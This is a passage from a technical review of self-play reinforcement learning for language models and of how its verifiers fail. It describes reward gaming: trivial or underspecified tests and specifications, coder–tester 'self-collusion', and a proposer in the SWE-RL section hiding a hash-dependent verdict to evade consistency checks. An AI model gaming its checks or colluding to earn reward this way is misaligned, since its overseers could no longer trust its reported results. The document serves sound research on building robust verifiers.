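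This suggests monitoring a test of the exact skill that the loop trains, alongside any broader average. The training gap gives an earlier warning, but it is harder to interpret. With a 5% leak, defective programs can make up far more than 5% of the pool. If nine proposals in ten fail the check, letting 5% of those through admits 4.5 failing programs for every ten sound ones, so they make up 31% of the pool. Agreement on a program with no definite output can widen the gap even if the solver behaves as before on sound programs. Measuring the gap on sound programs alone would better show whether the solver itself is getting worse.

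Monitoring also has to continue throughout training. In another run, the researchers kept the check strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy matched the clean run until step 400, but by step 450 it was 0.420, versus 0.674 in the clean run. By step 500 it had recovered only to 0.481, versus 0.686. Someone who stopped monitoring 200 steps after the leak began would have concluded that it was harmless.

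This result is hard to reconcile with the other 5% run, which had leakage from the start and finished almost level with the clean run. Late leakage may be more harmful, but variation between single runs is at least as plausible an explanation. The thresholds of 5% for a wider training gap and 40% for a collapse in accuracy are therefore rough.

### What a strict check can't guarantee

The claim that a strict check is enough comes from one 4-billion-parameter model working on deterministic tasks. With the check on, a solver rewarded only for self-agreement reached 0.67, even when the proposer's reward didn't use real outputs either. Presumably, once every task had one definite answer, the correct answer was common enough among the solver's attempts for self-agreement to favor it. The check doesn't ensure this. If a solver habitually gets Python's rounding of negative numbers wrong, a program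 that rounds a negative number can still pass the check, and self-agreement will reinforce the error.

R-Zero's mathematics questions also usually have one definite answer, but the labels it chose by voting became less accurate in every round. An equivalent strict check would be hard to build for these questions, because nobody can run a question written in English like a program to see whether it has a single answer. For essays and advice, a definite answer may not be desirable.

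A validity check also doesn't measure usefulness, as the valid but unhelpful theorems in the previous section showed. In the Python run with the check and both rewards based on real outputs, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while new problems kept arriving. It then learned more slowly until about step 440, mostly by training again on problems from the pool, and stopped improving after that. The researchers considered whether a slightly looser check might help by letting in more variety, but the strictest check gave the best final scores. They suggest bringing in outside tasks instead.

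### Proving a program correct

Checking one output is much easier than checking that a program works on every possible input. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses formal proof to cover every input. The proposer writes a specification, which states mathematically what inputs a function accepts and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a Rust program with hints for proving it correct, and a tool called Verus tries to complete the proof.

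One of the paper's examples is a function that finds the largest number in a list. Given a non-empty list, the specification requires a result that appears in the list and that no number in the list exceeds. If Verus accepts a program, the program returns such a result for every non-empty list, not just for a few test cases.

Verus can reject a correct program if the hints aren't good enough to prove it. GRPO would treat that rejection as a failure and make the correct program less likely. Wilf and colleagues avoid this by training the solver only on programs that Verus accepts, with at most one for each specification. The solver therefore learns nothing from a wrongly rejected program.

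In one test, a 3-billion-parameter coding model started with 274 specifications translated from an existing collection. After training on these and on new ones it wrote itself, it solved 25.3% of the problems in MBPP and 16.2% of those in HumanEval on the first attempt, using verified versions of these two standard coding benchmarks. The same model trained without the new specifications solved 11.0% of each. The results are averages over five runs.

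When Wilf and colleagues stopped checking solutions and trained on all of them, the scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, so the new problems gave little or no benefit without the proofs. This is strong evidence that a sound verifier helps in this setting, although training on every solution is a weak baseline. A filter based on unit tests might have scored in between.

### Specifications that ask for too little

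Verus proves that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what anyone wanted. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the proposer omits the requirement that the answer appear in the list. A program can then always return 2,147,483,647, the largest number that the data type allows. No number in any list exceeds it, so the proof succeeds. A specification can also put impossible conditions on the input, such as requiring a number to be both above 5 and below 3. Every program then passes, because there is no permitted input on which it could fail.

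Wilf and colleagues check each proposed specification by attaching it to an empty function and telling Verus to accept the function without a proof. They say this tests whether the specification is logically consistent as well as properly written. But the empty function contains an instruction to assume something false, and anything follows from a false assumption, so the test should catch errors of form but let weak or contradictory specifications through. On average, only 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed. The researchers don't measure how many specifications were too weak.

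A program that meets a weak specification correctly answers the problem as written, so marking it correct isn't a labeling error. But the problem is poor practice, and it could teach the solver that a function called "max_element" needn't find the largest element. The damage would be more serious if the specification were supposed to match a task in ordinary language, because a program could then earn reward while failing at the task.

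The design probably limits how fast weak specifications spread. Training doesn't change the proposer's weights, so the proposer has no reward to increase by leaving out requirements. Its prompt contains 12 earlier specifications, usually labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible for the current solver, and the system requests equal numbers of each kind. If the proposer were trained on a frontier reward, both roles could gain from a loophole that the solver found in about half its attempts, and they could collude even with a perfect proof checker.

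The lay summary of *Propose, Solve, Verify* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 hints that models could teach themselves in any field where correctness can be proved mathematically. That would also require a reliable way to specify what counts as correct, and most fields have nothing close to a complete specification.

### Code and tests with the same mistake

Most programmers use unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected outputs. Tests are much easier to write than specifications, but a wrong program can also pass them more easily. Wilf and colleagues give the example of a function that should recognise prime numbers. If the only test tries the number 3, a program that accepts only 3 will pass.

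A more serious problem can arise when a model writes both the program and the tests. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), one model writes a solution to a coding problem and then writes tests for it. If the solution passes every test, the system treats both as correct and trains on them. Suppose the problem asks for the median of a list, and the model fails to average the two middle numbers when the list has even length. Its program returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and its test also expects 3. The program passes, so training reinforces the mistake in both the program and the test.

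Because the model sees its solution when it writes the tests, it may be even more likely to repeat the error. In Zhou's experiments, a judge that could see a candidate answer accepted many mistakes that it would not have made alone.

More tests don't solve this if the tests share the program's error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition under which they help. Let p_u be the share of generated tests that are right, p₀₁ the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and p₀₀ the chance that it passes a wrong test. A right program passes every right test and no wrong ones. Its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is

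μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀

If μ is positive, enough independent tests will almost certainly rank the right program above the wrong one. If μ is negative, more tests make the wrong program more likely to rank higher.

Suppose 60% of the tests are right. A correct program passes all of those and fails the rest, so it scores 60%. A wrong program that passes half of the right tests and 10% of the wrong ones scores 34%. But if the wrong program and the wrong tests share a misunderstanding, the program might pass 90% of the wrong tests and score 66%, beating the correct program. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that wrong tests rarely favour wrong programs in practice, but they list exceptions, including ambiguous problems and tasks with only two possible outputs.

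Their system, CURE, avoids much of the danger by using trusted tests that come with the training problems. The coder earns reward only for passing these tests. The system treats a program as correct if it passes all of them, and uses those results to grade each model-written test. A test that every correct program passes earns one point for each incorrect program it catches. A test that fails any correct program loses one point for each incorrect program it doesn't catch.

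For example, suppose there are six right programs and ten wrong ones. A test that passes all six right programs and fails seven wrong ones scores 7. A test that fails one right program and passes four wrong ones scores −4. An obvious test that every program passes scores zero. If the tester were rewarded only for passing right programs, that useless test would get full marks.

CURE raised the code-generation accuracy of its 7B and 14B models by 5.3%. Wang, Yang and colleagues also used the trained tester to reward another model and report gains competitive with those from trusted tests. This would be useful for extending a small set of trusted tests, but the new model would inherit any blind spots in the tester.

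### Giving the coder and tester opposing rewards

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-collusion" for a related failure. If one model writes both the code and the tests, and can see the code when it writes the tests, it can earn an easy reward by writing trivial tests that the code will pass. The reward for the code offsets any penalty for weak tests. Designers can hide the code from the tester, but the tests then become generic and miss bugs specific to that program.

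Code-A1 instead trains two models, a coder and a tester, and lets the tester see the coder's program. The coder gets a higher reward when its program passes the tests, and the tester gets a higher reward when the program fails. An easy test therefore helps the coder but lowers the tester's reward, so the two no longer share an incentive to keep tests easy. Half of the tester's reward depends on whether its tests are valid. If no earlier failures are on record, the tester gets 0.5 for five valid but trivial tests and 1 for five valid tests that the program fails.

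Code-A1's coder and tester are separate models with opposing rewards, but they can still share misunderstandings because they start from the same saved model. A tester that misread the problem could also earn reward by failing correct code. Code-A1 prevents this by running a trusted solution to each training problem on the tester's inputs. If the tester predicted the wrong output, the system replaces it with the solution's output and keeps the test.

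The tester therefore chooses which cases to try, and the trusted solution determines the correct outputs. Absolute Zero divides the work similarly, with the proposer choosing a program and Python finding its output. Code-A1 replaces human-written tests, but it still needs a trusted solution to each of its 9,688 training problems.

According to Wang, Yan and colleagues, coding models trained with Code-A1 did better than models trained on human-annotated tests at three sizes, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They also did better than a self-play version in which one model wrote both the code and the tests, but couldn't see the code when it wrote the tests. Code-A1 and the self-play version differ in the number of models, their rewards and whether the test writer can see the code, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

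### Self-play on real software

In real software, the original code, before a bug is inserted, serves as another trusted solution. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* describes a Meta-led system in which one model both inserts bugs and repairs them. Its checks on proposed bugs are among the most detailed of any system here.

The proposer submits the bug, a list of test files, a script to run them, a program to read the results, and a change that deletes or weakens tests so that they no longer reveal the bug. The solver later sees that last change in reverse, as a statement of what the repaired code must do. The system runs a series of checks before it accepts the package:

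- The chosen tests pass on the original code.
- Enough of them fail once the bug is in place.
- Weakening the tests hides at least some of those failures.
- Every file that the bug changes contributes to it. The system restores one file at a time and confirms that at least one failing test then passes.

Before it grades a repair, the system restores the original test files, so the solver can't pass by editing them. It also deletes the project's history, which could contain the answer. The proposer still writes the script and the program that reads the results, so part of the grading depends on the proposer's own code.

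The proposer's reward is −1 if its package fails the checks. If the package passes but the solver always or never repairs the bug, the reward is −0.8. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the solve rate.

The 32-billion-parameter model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a version trained on human-provided problem descriptions and tests. The researchers then replaced the proposer's reward with a score of 1 for passing the checks and −1 for failing them. The solver did almost as well, so rewarding difficulty added little once the bugs were valid. They suspect the solve rate is too noisy and gives too little detail to teach the proposer how to write better bugs.

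However, a valid bug wasn't necessarily a useful one. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the proposer tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. The solver learned more when the prompt told the proposer to remove large pieces of code, and more still when some prompts told it to undo past changes to the project. People wrote those instructions, and the checks would have accepted many of the trivial bugs.

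The paper also explains how a proposer could, in theory, evade a check for consistent results. If it controlled a test, it could make the verdict depend on a number calculated from the exact text of the solver's code. The same code would always get the same result, so running the test twice would not expose the trick. Different repairs, however, would pass or fail as if at random. The proposer could add an exception so that the original code always passed. Using the project's own tests blocks this version, but the proposer might hide the same trick in the program itself.

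The researchers advise basing proposals on large and varied collections of real code, keeping the proposer close to its initial instructions, and stopping self-play before the proposer settles on a narrow strategy. They did not test this advice against a proposer that was trying to evade the checks. Their paper describes a research experiment, so it doesn't establish how Meta checks model-written environments when it trains the models it releases.

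## Separating the evaluator from the proposer's information

Nobody can run a question about history or a web page the way Python runs a program, so another model usually has to evaluate it. That model's agreement is worth little if the proposer's mistakes can also reach the evaluator. In the earlier bridge example, the wrong label (1927 instead of 1932) can reach the evaluator in four ways:

- **Shared weights.** The evaluator is the same model as the proposer, or a copy of it, and tends to confuse the same two dates.
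- **Shared training labels.** The evaluator has already trained on a question for which the proposer made the same mistake.
- **Shared evidence.** The evaluator reads the same document and misreads it in the same way, or the document itself is wrong.
- **Sight of the answer.** The evaluator sees "1927" before deciding and accepts it because it looks reasonable.

Separate weights deal with only the first of these, and only partly if both models start from the same base model. A second network trained on the same labels will learn 1927 just as the first did. It can also misread the same document, or defer to an answer it has seen.

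### Six answers to each question

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies for the false agreement they had found in Dr. Zero. In the simpler one, multi-sample verification, the model used in the loop answers each proposed question six more times, three times with the source document and three times without it. It never sees the proposer's label. The question enters training only if at least two answers in each set agree and the two majorities match. The majority answer then replaces the proposer's label.

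Suppose the model answers the bridge question with 1932, 1932 and 1927 when it has the document, and with 1932, 1931 and 1932 when it doesn't. Both majorities are 1932, so the question enters training with a corrected label. If the majority with the document were 1927, the check would reject the question because the majorities would differ. But if the model answers 1927 at least twice in each set, the question enters training with the wrong label. All six answers come from one model, so they can share a mistake, and a majority vote can't catch a mistake that most of the answers share.

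The check also favours easy questions. Assume the model is always right when it has the document, and that its wrong answers without the document are scattered. The check then admits a question half the time if the model gets it right half the time without the document, but only about 10% of the time if the model gets it right one time in five. The check therefore discards many of the hard questions that Dr. Zero's reward encourages.

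### How CrossFit works

Their main method, CrossFit, doesn't check the labels. It changes which solver scores the proposer's questions:

1. The system assigns each source document to group A or group B once. Every question from that document stays in the same group.
2. The first round runs exactly as in Dr. Zero.
3. Two auxiliary solvers then train on the admitted questions, one only on group A and the other only on group B.
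4. In the next round, the solver trained on A answers each new question from B five times, and the solver trained on B does the same for A. The number of answers that match the label determines the proposer's reward, under Dr. Zero's usual formula.
5. The main solver trains on all the admitted questions from both groups. This is the model the loop is meant to improve, and its answers no longer affect the proposer's reward.

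Suppose the bridge document is in group A. The auxiliary solver that scores its questions has trained only on group B, so the 1927 label wasn't in its training data. If it answers 1932 all five times, no answer matches the label and the proposer earns nothing. In the ordinary loop, a solver that had learned the wrong date could have earned the proposer 0.75. The auxiliary solver doesn't have to be right, because five answers of 1930 would also earn the proposer nothing.

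CrossFit therefore depends on feedback provenance, the record of which data trained the model that supplies a reward. If the system sent some of group A's questions to the wrong auxiliary solver, that solver could learn and reward the errors it was not supposed to be exposed to.

The name comes from a statistical technique that fits a model to one part of a dataset and uses it to make predictions for another part. Chen and colleagues borrow the idea of excluding data, but the technique's mathematical guarantees do not carry over because their proposer keeps changing the questions.

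### What changed during training

The table gives the third-round results as percentages. The first four columns come from the GPT-6 Astra audit, and search accuracy is the average over the seven search benchmarks.

| | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B | Label truth, 4B | Label truth, 9B | Search accuracy, 4B | Search accuracy, 9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained model | – | – | – | – | 38.4 | 40.9 |
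| Dr. Zero | 6.1 | 8.8 | 74.7 | 73.7 | 40.0 | 42.8 |
| With verification | 5.7 | 7.2 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| With CrossFit | 3.0 | 3.7 | 81.9 | 85.1 | 48.8 | 51.2 |
| With both | 2.0 | 1.7 | 84.3 | 87.8 | 49.1 | 51.5 |

Verification reduced false agreement only slightly. With the 4B model, it didn't raise the share of correct labels. Its gains in search accuracy amount to about ten of the 1,325 test questions, so they could easily be due to chance.

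CrossFit cut false agreement by more than half at both model sizes. It also made the labels more accurate, although nothing in the method checks them, probably because wrong labels now brought the proposer less reward and it learned to write fewer of them. The scoring solvers' answers to wrongly labelled questions also matched the label less often. The rate fell from 24% to about 17% with the 4B model and from about 33% to 25% with the 9B model.

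Lost credit rose from 2.0% to 3.8% for the 4B model and from 2.5% to 4.1% for the 9B model. A solver that hasn't learned a wrong label is more likely to give the right answer and have it marked wrong. As a result, agreement slightly understated accuracy under CrossFit instead of overstating it, as it had in the ordinary loop.

CrossFit's search accuracy was 8.8 points higher than Dr. Zero's for the 4B model and 8.4 points higher for the 9B model. About half of this lead had appeared by the end of the second round, the first in which the auxiliary solvers set the reward. CrossFit also beat Search-R1, which trains on existing questions and answers, by 8.7 and 7.8 points.

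This improvement is surprisingly large. Dr. Zero raised the untrained models' scores by less than 2 points, and changing only who scored the proposer's questions raised them by more than 10. Better labels probably explain only part of this. Adding verification to CrossFit improved the labels by another 2 to 3 points, but raised search accuracy by only 0.3. CrossFit may also have led the proposer to write more useful questions, because a solver that hasn't practised on a document gives a different estimate of how hard questions about that document are.

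Each version of the full loop appears to have been run only once per model, and no one seems to have independently replicated the results as of early October 2026. The gain in search accuracy is therefore less certain than its size suggests.

### Replaying the same questions

In the full loop, CrossFit changes both the scoring solver and the questions that the proposer later writes. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues saved 3,000 questions with their labels, had solvers with different training histories answer them, and applied the same matching rule to every solver's answers. The table shows false agreement as a percentage.

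| Solver that answers the saved questions | 4B | 9B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dr. Zero's ordinary solver | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Separate solver, trained on the same sources | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Separate solver, trained on all the data | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Two solvers, questions split at random | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Two solvers, questions split by source document | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Split by source document, half the training updates | 0.5 | 0.2 |

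A separate solver that had trained on the same sources was no better than the ordinary one, so separate weights gave no protection by themselves. Splitting the questions at random helped only a little, probably because questions from one document often end up in both groups. If a document yields four questions, there is a 7 in 8 chance that the solver scoring one of them has trained on at least one of the others. Splitting by document removed this overlap, and false agreement almost disappeared.

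The two auxiliary solvers together receive twice as many training updates as the main solver. This does not explain the result, since halving their updates made almost no difference (last row). Verification without a split left false agreement at 4.3% and 5.6% on the saved questions.

These controls are strong evidence that most of the false agreement in Dr. Zero came from training on labels from the same documents. They are weaker evidence about search accuracy, because Chen and colleagues ran them only on the saved questions and didn't test search in a full loop with a random split or a same-source evaluator.

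False agreement was also much higher in the full CrossFit loop (3.0% and 3.7%) than in the replay, where the questions are fixed. In the full loop, the proposer can adapt its questions to a new evaluator, and it still earns reward from any mistakes that the auxiliary solvers share. The main solver trains on every document, so it may also account for some of the difference if its answers count towards the audit's average.

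### What a split by document leaves open

All the solvers start from the same base model, so CrossFit can't remove a mistake that the model learned in pretraining. If the base model gives 1927 as the year the bridge opened, both auxiliary solvers may do the same. A scoring model from another company might help, but the surveys of judge errors found that models from different companies also share many mistakes.

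Documents can overlap too. A page about the bridge and a page about its city might both lead the proposer to the wrong date. If the system assigns the two pages at random, they land in different groups half the time, and the solver that scores one has trained on the error from the other. Putting related documents in the same group would reduce this problem, and Chen and colleagues name this as a next step.

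CrossFit also raised the reserved computing time by 72% for the 4B model and 79% for the 9B model. Verification raised it by about 90%, and the two together took more than 2.6 times as much computing time as Dr. Zero. But extra computing time alone probably doesn't explain CrossFit's better results. Dr. Zero gained less than a point of search accuracy per round, and its gains were shrinking, so a few more rounds would be unlikely to close a gap of more than 8 points.

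### A document the solver can't see

CrossFit restricts what the evaluator has trained on, while *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) restricts what it can read. *SPICE* trains one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question with an answer taken from the text, and the solver sees only the question. The researchers argue that when both roles have the same information, the questions offer no real challenge and become simpler and more repetitive.

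Hiding the document from the solver also makes the label less dependent on the solver's beliefs. In R-Zero, the solver's most common answer becomes the label even when it is wrong. For the same mistake to become the label in SPICE, the proposer would have to make it while reading the document. This helps most with facts that the model remembers badly but can read accurately.

Information can still pass from the proposer to the solver through their shared weights and through the proposer's labels, which the solver trains on. SPICE draws 128 documents in each of 640 training steps from a collection of 20,000, so each document comes up about four times on average. The solver could therefore learn an error from one question and repeat it on a later question about the same document, as in Dr. Zero.

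SPICE also doesn't check that the document supports the label. It treats any correctly formatted question as valid. Liu and colleagues say that using real documents ensures factual accuracy, but the benchmark gains they report don't measure how many labels were right.

The test of whether both roles improve has the same limitation. When later versions of the proposer wrote questions for a fixed solver, the solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35%. When later versions of the solver answered a fixed proposer's questions, the rate rose from 55% to 85%. Harder questions and a better solver would produce these results, but so would worse labels and a solver that had learned to copy them. At least some of the improvement was real, since the model also did better on outside benchmarks.

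Another problem is that a solver may be able to answer a correctly labelled question without the intended reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the proposer used a passage about eclipses to write a question asking for the distance to a star that an alien moon exactly covers. The solver is supposed to compare the apparent sizes of the two bodies, but the correct option, 149,600,000 km, is also the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A solver that recognised the number could choose it without any calculation.

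SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on 11 benchmarks from 35.8% to 44.9%, compared with 39.5% for R-Zero and 43.0% for a version in which a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions. In a separate comparison, SPICE scored 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. That difference doesn't show how much the hidden information matters, because removing the documents also removes a supply of new topics and facts.

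### Letting a checker read the evidence

An evaluator without access to the evidence has trouble telling a hard question from a wrongly labelled one. Giving it the evidence lets it test whether the label follows, but it may misread the evidence in the same way as the proposer.

In *Search Self-play*, the proposer starts with an answer, searches for information about it, and writes a question that should lead to it. A checker then reads the results of those searches and tries to answer the question without searching or seeing the intended answer. The solver trains on the question only if the checker's answer matches the intended one.

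When the proposer starts from a given answer, its errors appear in the question instead of the label. For example, if the given answer is 1927, the proposer may mistakenly ask when the bridge opened. A checker that reads the page correctly will answer 1932, and the system will reject the question. The 50,000 starting answers come from public training sets, so the approach still uses some human data. The default checker in the experiments was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is larger than most of the models being trained. It didn't train on the loop's questions, so it couldn't pick up new errors from the proposer.

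The proposer can still exploit the checker's limited set of documents. Suppose it has found biographies of five people and writes the question, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The checker can answer by comparing the five, but a solver searching the whole web cannot determine which people the question refers to. To discourage such questions, the researchers add unrelated documents to the checker's input.

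This makes the trick less reliable but doesn't rule it out. Even if all four extra documents were biographies of other people, one of them would be about the earliest-born person only 4 times in 9, assuming the birth dates are in random order. Most extra documents will be less relevant than biographies.

The table gives the average scores of a 7-billion-parameter model, in percent, on three benchmarks of simple questions and four that need several steps.

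| Checking method | Simple questions | Several steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| No check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check, no extra documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check, 1 extra document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check, 4 extra documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check, 7 extra documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

The check clearly helped with simple questions. The results for harder ones are less convincing, because only the version with four extra documents did much better than no check. The researchers chose four based on scores on the same benchmarks they use for their main results, so the 41.6% may be partly luck.

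### A verifier that stays fixed

*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier, while one trainable model writes and solves the questions. The verifier checks whether the proposer's search results support its answer. It also tries each question without tools, and the system discards questions the verifier can answer from memory. Freezing the verifier prevents it from learning new errors during training. But it still has the starting model's blind spots, and it sees the proposed answer along with the evidence, which made judges in earlier experiments far too lenient.

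The proposer has to build a chain of facts across several documents before writing its question. Its reward then depends on how much searching the solver needs. If some but not all of the solver's attempts succeed, the proposer earns

0.2 + 0.8 × min(h/10, 1)

where h is the smallest number of different searches in any successful attempt. Suppose three attempts succeed after 4, 7 and 12 searches. Then h is 4 and the reward is 0.52. This catches questions that look hard because the solver often fails, but that one quick search can answer.

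Tan and colleagues had GLM-5, a model outside the loop, judge 10,000 questions from each version of the proposer. With ordinary instructions, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model wrote questions that gave away the answer or lacked support 29% of the time. Requiring a chain of facts reduced this to 16%, and training reduced it to 6%. The share of questions that needed several documents rose from 24% to 79%. These results are encouraging, although GLM-5 may have missed errors that it shares with the proposer.

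SearchMaster's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, rose from 30.1% to 60.2%. A simpler version of self-play reached 45.2%. Both versions used the same verifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much the verifier contributed.

The rewards also create an incentive, unrelated to correctness, to make more searches even if they find nothing. Both roles lose up to 0.5 if they open too many documents relative to the number of searches they make. A solver that opens ten documents after four searches loses the full 0.5, but with three more searches it loses nothing. If every successful attempt adds three new searches, the proposer's reward also rises by 0.24. The large benchmark gains suggest, though, that much of the extra searching was useful.

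### When it helps to adapt together

A frozen evaluator can fall behind the model it evaluates. In *CAFE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that a search agent needs feedback that adapts along with it. In their system, one model acts as both the agent and a critic. The agent can ask for advice mid-search, and the critic reads the search so far and suggests what to try next. The researchers first train the model on examples of such advice from a stronger model.

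On 2WikiMultihopQA, a benchmark of questions that need several documents, five rounds of training only the critic raised the score from 67.7 to 71.3. Training only the agent raised it to 83.6, slightly below an earlier peak, and alternating between the two raised it to 86.6. In the last three rounds, each version of the agent did best with the critic from the same round, so the two had adapted to each other.

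That last result would be a warning sign in a grader, but it is much less worrying here because the critic advises the agent and doesn't decide whether the final answer is right. The reward for the answer comes from the dataset's reference answers, and there is no proposer. If the critic and agent share a mistake, the agent earns no reward for its wrong answer. CAFE is therefore good evidence for training an adviser alongside the agent, but not for training a grader that way.

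### Why execution was enough and sampling wasn't

*Survive or Collapse* found that a strict admission check kept training stable under every reward it tested. Dr. Zero also used an admission check, multi-sample verification, yet most of the false agreement remained. The main reason for the difference is that the first check runs programs in Python, so its results don't depend on any model's judgment, while multi-sample verification relies on six answers from the same model that may be wrong.

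The two experiments also measured success differently. *Survive or Collapse* tested whether accuracy collapsed, while Chen and colleagues measured false agreement. By the first standard, Dr. Zero was already stable over three rounds without any new check, since its search scores rose.

A strict execution check doesn't necessarily pass that second test. When *Survive or Collapse* combined its check with rewards that never used the real outputs, the solver's average reward still exceeded its accuracy by 16 points during training. In Dr. Zero, agreement exceeded the solver's accuracy by only 4 to 6 points. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the execution check prevented collapse without removing shared errors.

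For questions that no program can check, the replay suggests that a designer should change the evaluator before generating more answers from the same model. With half the auxiliary training, CrossFit added 36% to the 4B model's computing time and left 0.5% false agreement on the saved questions. Verification added 90% to computing time and left 4.3% false agreement.
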